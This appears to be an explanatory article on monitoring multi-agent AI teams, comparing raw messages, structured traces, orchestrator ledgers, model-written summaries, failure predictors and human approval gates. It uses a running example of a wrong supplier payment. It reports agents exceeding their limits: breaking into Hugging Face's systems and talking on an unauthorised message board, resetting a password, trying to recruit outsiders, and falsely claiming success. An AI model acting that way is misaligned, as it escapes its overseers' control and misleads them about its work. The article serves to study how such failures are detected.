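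A monitor that checks only step 21 finds a genuine supplier, a genuine invoice and the right amount. The account number also matches a company record, though an old one. The instruction is wrong only because of step 15, so the monitor has to remember that step and connect it with step 21 before the payment worker acts. After that, the company may not get the money back.

Zhao and colleagues call this kind of mistake a stale-state read, meaning a step uses an earlier version of something that has since changed. Whether a monitor can catch it depends heavily on what the monitor reads.

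### Raw messages

The raw messages in this run contain both account numbers, so a careful reader has the information needed to stop the payment. A reader who goes through every message also doesn't have to rely on someone else's choice of what matters.

Watching a run live takes a lot of time. A person might keep up with one run of 71 messages, but not with dozens at once. A model reads faster, but if it re-reads the whole conversation after every new message, the total amount it reads grows quickly, as it does for the agents. Dubey (2026) points out in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* that having a second model judge every step can cost more than the agent itself.

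An incident in July 2026 shows how large a record can get. OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their cyber skills. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 of the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. At 30 seconds each, one person would need about 583 hours to read them, or nearly 15 working weeks. No orchestrator directed this exchange. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, and nobody had authorised the message board they used. A monitor that read only a team's approved channels would have missed the whole exchange.

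Even the approved messages may leave out the evidence. If the records worker reports "supplier details found" and the account number appears only in a tool result, a monitor that reads only messages can't compare the two numbers.

### Structured traces

A structured trace arranges a run as calls inside other calls. Many developers do this with OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does. It records each operation as a span, an entry with a name, start and end times, a status and the identifier of the operation that started it. A program can use these identifiers to draw the run as a tree.

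OpenTelemetry's conventions for AI agents give common names to the main operations: *invoke_agent* for a call to an agent, *chat* for a call to a language model and *execute_tool* for the use of a tool. They also name details such as the model and the number of tokens. The payment run might look like this, with most of the model calls left out:

```
invoke_agent  Orchestrator                 38.0 s   no error
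    chat                                    2.1 s   no error
    invoke_agent  Records worker            4.0 s   no error
        execute_tool  look_up_supplier      0.3 s   no error
    invoke_agent  Records worker            5.2 s   no error
        execute_tool  update_supplier       0.4 s   no error
    invoke_agent  Payment worker            3.7 s   no error
        execute_tool  send_payment          0.9 s   no error
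```

This saves a lot of reading. A person can see at a glance which worker used which tool, and a program can spot a tool that has failed six times in a row or a worker that has been silent for ten minutes. It is also a good place to attach rules, such as one that holds every *send_payment* call until somebody approves it.

But the tree doesn't contain the account numbers. The conventions treat the text of messages and tool results as optional because it can be long or private. If a developer leaves it out, the tree records the steps of a wrong payment without showing that the account number was wrong.

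Structure can also mislead a monitor that learns what a normal run looks like. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MAESTRO*, ran 12 example teams, including one based on Magentic-One, at least 20 times each. Between pairs of runs by the same team, the sets of agent-to-agent calls had an average overlap of 0.86 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the average similarity in the order of the calls was only 0.65. An alarm for a call between two agents that normally never communicate might therefore be useful, but one for an unusual order would probably go off all the time.

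### Failures without an error signal

Ma and colleagues also sorted the failures in their experiments by type.

| Type of failure | Share |
|---|---|
| Missing or underspecified output | 47.61% |
| Wrong fact or entity | 27.66% |
| Empty answer | 15.96% |
| Software exception | 6.38% |
| Timeout | 1.86% |
| Other | 0.54% |

They describe 75.17% of the failures as silent, meaning that the team finished normally but gave a plausible-looking answer that was wrong or unusable. Apart from a small discrepancy, these are the failures in the first two rows. Ordinary software monitoring would miss even more than this figure suggests, because only exceptions and timeouts, about 8% of the failures, would reliably appear as errors in a structured trace. A simple extra check could catch the empty answers.

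A model could read the content instead, but different models can interpret the same content differently. Ma and colleagues gave three judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o and GPT-OSS-120B, the final response and the correct answer for each run. The judges often agreed on whether a response was right but disagreed on how it had failed. When one team apologised that its tools could not determine a politician's country, GPT-OSS-120B classed the response as an empty answer, while Gemini classed it as a wrong fact. Ma and colleagues illustrate the disagreement with a chart and examples, so it is hard to tell how common it is. The disagreement matters if the type of failure decides what happens next, for example if an empty answer triggers a retry and a wrong fact goes to a person.

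A live monitor that tracks elapsed time can detect that a team isn't finishing, which these judges may miss. In some runs, a team repeated the correct answer in an endless review loop and never delivered it. A judge that reads the text afterwards may count such a run as a success because the text contains the answer.

### The orchestrator's ledger

An orchestrator's ledger is much shorter than either record, and someone who checks on a run every few minutes may have time to read only that. It is short because it summarizes the orchestrator's interpretation of events, so if that interpretation is wrong, the ledger will usually contain the same mistake.

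A good example of a very short ledger comes from a system for mathematical research. Cao, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *MechMath Agent Team*, use a task ledger with four fields: an identifier, a description of the task, its owner and its status. A similar ledger for the payment run would be:

| ID | Task | Owner | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Look up the supplier's account number | Records worker | Done |
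| 5 | Update the supplier's record | Records worker | Done |
| 6 | Pay the supplier $4,000 | Payment worker | In progress |

Every row is accurate, but nothing in the table would make a reader stop the payment. A longer ledger could list the account number under "verified facts", but if the orchestrator had copied the old number there, the payment would look safer than it was.

Cao and colleagues let only the orchestrator change the ledger, under fixed rules, so a worker can't mark its own task as finished. Software checks that each pending task has an owner and that the fields are consistent. They argue that this design stops agents from using vague language to invent progress and makes the work auditable.

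The design rules out one kind of false entry, but the orchestrator still needs evidence before it writes "done". In MechMath the agents hand over their work in files, and the orchestrator passes each file to the next agent without reading it. This keeps its context small, but it also means that the status can't reflect the orchestrator's own judgement of the mathematics. The evidence has to come from agents that review the proofs and from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs mechanically. If Lean accepts a proof, that is strong evidence whatever the ledger contains, and a company paying invoices has no equivalent check. Even with Lean, someone still has to make sure that the formal statement matches the original problem.

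Cao and colleagues report that the system solved 11 mathematical problems in the two months that they and their collaborators used it. This result reflects the whole system, including the proof checker and the mathematicians who could step in. It doesn't measure how often the ledger was wrong, or whether someone who read only the ledger would have noticed.

A ledger can also understate progress. In one design that Ma and colleagues tested, a worker sometimes returned the correct answer, but the planning agent kept rejecting it until time ran out. A ledger kept by that agent would probably have shown a lack of progress, and a person relying on it might have told the team to search again.

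So a ledger is good evidence of what the orchestrator is treating as true, but weaker evidence of what has happened. If each entry linked to the tool result behind it, a monitor could open a few of those results and compare them with the entries. In the payment run, the link would lead to the lookup at step 12, and a program could then check whether that record had changed since. Researchers could test how much the links help by giving one monitor the ledger alone, another the ledger with links, and a third the full trace, all from the same runs.

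### Summaries written by another model

A separate model can read the raw messages and write a summary for the monitor. Because it didn't make the plan, it may flag assumptions the orchestrator didn't check. It can also adapt the summary to the reader, for instance by listing every payment and where its account number came from.

The model still has to leave details out of its summary before anyone knows which ones will matter. At step 15, "updated the supplier's record" is a sensible summary of a routine change, but it omits the number that becomes crucial six steps later. Before a payment, a live monitor could go back to the original text, as RCTA does when it searches a finished run.

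Agents' descriptions of their own work can also influence the reader. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026), a paper about agents that claim success when they have failed, compared several model judges. The best was a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that apparently did not see the agents' closing messages. A monitor could therefore perform worse if the summary it reads begins with the agent's announcement that everything is complete.

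### How early an alarm can come

A monitor can raise an alarm only once there is some sign of trouble, and the signs may come late. *When Evidence is Sparse* (2026) looked back over conversations and agent runs and rated how relevant each turn was to the failure. Only a small fraction of turns were highly relevant, and these tended to come later.

Zhao and colleagues tested this by giving prediction methods the first 25%, 50% and 75% of a run, as well as the whole run. They measured how likely each method was to assign a higher risk score to a randomly chosen failed run than to a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing would get 0.5, and they set 0.70 as the minimum for a useful warning.

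On 660 runs of tau-bench, in which agents handle customer-service requests, no method reached 0.70, even with the complete run. On 376 software-repair runs from SWE-Gym, a method that used only the size of the run scored 0.794 after the first quarter. Adding information about which steps depended on which raised the score by 0.005, a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

The software result is less useful for a live monitor than it seems. Failed runs in that collection tend to be shorter than successful ones, and the test cuts every run at a fraction of its final length. A method that receives 10 steps as the first quarter of a run can therefore infer that the run will end at step 40. A real monitor at step 10 doesn't know whether the run will last 15 steps or 200. Zhao and colleagues themselves warn that a good score at 25% does not mean a monitor can raise an alarm at a known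 time.

The methods in that test mainly used the structure of a run, while *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) also uses the content. It trains a small neural network on past runs labelled only as successes or failures. After every step, the network estimates the chance that the run will fail within the next chosen number of steps, and it raises an alarm when the estimate crosses a threshold.

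In one example, a phone-support agent has to restore picture messaging. A successful run and a failed one start with the same steps. In the successful run, the agent then changes the phone's network mode. In the failed run, it calls a tool that isn't available and repeats earlier repairs, and the monitor raises an alarm at step 13, seven steps before the run ends. The monitor could hardly have raised it during the shared steps, since the successful run began with them too.

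Huang and colleagues set the threshold so that about 10% of successful runs would cause a false alarm. PrefixGuard then detected between 56.1% and 93.0% of failed runs on four sets of tasks, averaged over different warning periods. The 10% target is based on earlier runs, so the actual false-alarm rate on new runs can be higher or lower.

Judging a monitor requires knowing how early it raises an alarm as well as how many failures it detects. On three of the four sets, two older methods detected between 81% and 100% of the failures, but their alarms came just before the run ended. An alarm at the last step may still stop a wrong answer from reaching the user, but it comes too late to prevent an action taken halfway through the run, such as a payment.

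PrefixGuard learns from final outcomes, so it may miss harm that doesn't affect them. When Huang and colleagues checked 265 successful runs on retail tasks against five rules about tool use, they found violations in 21. A company that cares about those rules has to check for violations separately.

### Three ways to detect a failure

Dubey compared a statistical monitor, a set of fixed checks and a model judge. The agents were small open models and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Dubey deliberately introduced many of the failures.

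The statistical monitor learns from successful runs what the next step usually looks like. It measures how surprising each new step is and raises an alarm when enough surprise has built up. The fixed checks need no training. One recalculates the total in the agent's answer from the tool results, and another checks whether the agent made every tool call the task required.

| Method | Failures detected | False alarms |
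|---|---|---|
| Statistical monitor | 54% | 17% |
| Recalculating the total | 60% | 0 of 63 |
| The same, plus the check on required calls | 96% | 0 of 63 |
| Model judge (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 54.8% | 5.2% |

The first three rows come from the same runs, while the judge's results come from a different sample. There were no false alarms in 63 successful runs, but the true false-alarm rate could still be nearly 5%. A second test of the fixed checks on 120 later runs gave similar results, with detection rates of 54% and 93% and no false alarms in 64 successful runs.

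These checks do well because they use the tool results rather than the agent's account of them. They work only when a developer can say in advance what the answer should be calculated from and which calls the task needs. They can also pass a wrong answer. In the travel-planning run, a check on the sum would have passed even though the lodging price had been misread.

The judge and the statistical monitor missed different problems. On one set of runs, the judge detected every case in which the agent drifted from its goal, but only 18% of the cases in which bad data had entered the agent's context. The monitor detected all of the bad-data cases. Using both may therefore be better than choosing the one with the higher overall score.

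A statistical monitor also has to learn what is normal for the team it watches. When Dubey trained one on runs by a Qwen model and used it on a Llama model doing the same kind of task, it raised false alarms on 75% of successful runs and ranked runs by risk hardly better than chance. Retraining it on the Llama model's own successful runs fixed most of the problem. A company that replaces the model in one of its agents should therefore expect to recalibrate the monitor.

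Failures that arose on their own were harder to detect than introduced ones, and without recalibration the monitors ranked these runs no better than chance. Zhao and colleagues planted stale-state reads in 82 places, and monitors caught only 6% to 12% of them at a 5% false-alarm rate. The planted errors failed the team's own tests for realism, so the team doesn't treat the result as evidence about real runs. It is still unclear how well any of these monitors would catch the wrong account number.

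Zhang, Zhu and colleagues trained a language model with 7 billion parameters for live auditing. They gave it pairs of partial runs that were identical except that one included the decisive error, so that it would learn when to switch from "continue" to "alarm". It did better than much larger models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. But its training collection leaves out successful runs with an invalid tool call or a step that strayed from its goal, even when the agents recovered. Real teams often make mistakes and repair them, and those runs are the most likely to cause false alarms.

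Another option is to compare new steps with known failures. *EAGER* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) argues that a team that always does the same job tends to fail in the same few ways. Its program compares each agent's reasoning with past failures and prompts the agent to reconsider if it finds a match. On three systems, it scored between 73.57% and 86.18% on F1, a measure that combines the share of failures found with the share of alarms that are correct. Detection took about five seconds, which is fast enough for most work. But the payment in the example took less than one second, so the program would have to hold the payment until the check was complete.

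After an alarm, Dubey's program returned the run to the last step at which the agent had gathered facts and let it continue from there. This repaired 45% of the failures, compared with 16% when the agent simply tried again, and raised the overall success rate from 52% to 73%.

### What false alarms cost

When few runs fail, a person can spend most of their time checking false alarms, even if the monitor's false-alarm rate seems low. Suppose a company has 1,000 runs, 5% of which fail, and a monitor that detects 80% of failures and raises false alarms on 10% of successful runs. The monitor flags 40 of the 50 failed runs but also 95 of the 950 successful ones, so only about 30% of its alarms are real. If half of the runs failed, the same monitor would raise 400 correct alarms and 50 false ones, and about 89% would be real. Researchers often test monitors on collections of runs with many failures,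 so the alarms look more trustworthy there than they would in a system that mostly works.

It also matters whether a rate applies to a whole run or to each message. If a monitor has a 1% chance of a false alarm at each message, independently of the others, the chance of at least one false alarm in a run of 71 messages is 1 − 0.99⁷¹, or about 51%.

In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, a simple detector that flagged 10% of runs found 72% of agents' false claims of success, and half of its flags were wrong. For every 1,000 runs, a reviewer would read 100, find about 50 false claims and miss about 19. The best model judge, flagging the same number of runs, found only 13% of the false claims. Reading 100 runs to find 50 problems is a reasonable use of time for a company checking insurance claims, but it would be hard to justify for restaurant recommendations.

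### Approval before irreversible actions

Some actions are too risky to leave to an alarm that may come late. For example, Magentic-One's agents tried to reset a password after their repeated logins got an account suspended. Fourney and colleagues also saw agents try to recruit people outside the team to help with a task. The agents were trying to finish their work, and an orchestrator's ledger could easily list such actions as new ways to make progress.

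One safeguard is to require a person's approval before any irreversible action, such as a payment, a deletion or an email. This doesn't depend on predicting whether the run will fail. It would have stopped the password reset and an email to a stranger.

Human approval is already common in everyday use. Ma and colleagues cite a survey of teams that run agents in production, in which almost half of the applications took fewer than five steps before a person evaluated the work. At that rate, a run of 71 steps would need at least 14 interruptions, which would take up much of the time the agents were supposed to save.

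Whether an approval is worth the interruption depends on what it costs and what it prevents. Let *p* be the chance that an action is wrong, *d* the chance that the person notices, *L* the loss if the action goes ahead and *c* the cost of the person's time. Approval is worthwhile on average if

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose one payment in 1,000 is wrong, the person checking notices half of the wrong ones, and each check takes 30 seconds at $60 an hour. Each check then costs $0.50. For a $4,000 payment, it prevents an average loss of 0.001 × 0.5 × $4,000 = $2, so it is worthwhile. For a $100 payment, it prevents an average loss of only $0.05. The cost of a check equals the average loss it prevents when the payment is $1,000, so a company could reasonably ask for approval only above that amount.

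The weak point in this calculation is *d*. Someone who has approved 200 correct payments in a row may stop reading the requests, and then each approval takes time and prevents very little. Sending fewer requests would help, and so would including more detail in each one. A person who sees only "Pay the supplier $4,000 for this month's invoice?" has no reason to refuse. If the request also showed the account number, the time the agent looked it up and any later change to the supplier's record, the error in the example would be hard to miss. The program that writes the request should take these details from the tool results, since the orchestrator got them wrong.

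A list of irreversible actions also has gaps. It would not have prevented the account suspension, which came from repeated login attempts that were each harmless on their own. A limit on failed logins would have worked better. The program could pause the run after the third failure and ask a person what to do, and nobody would have to watch the run before then.
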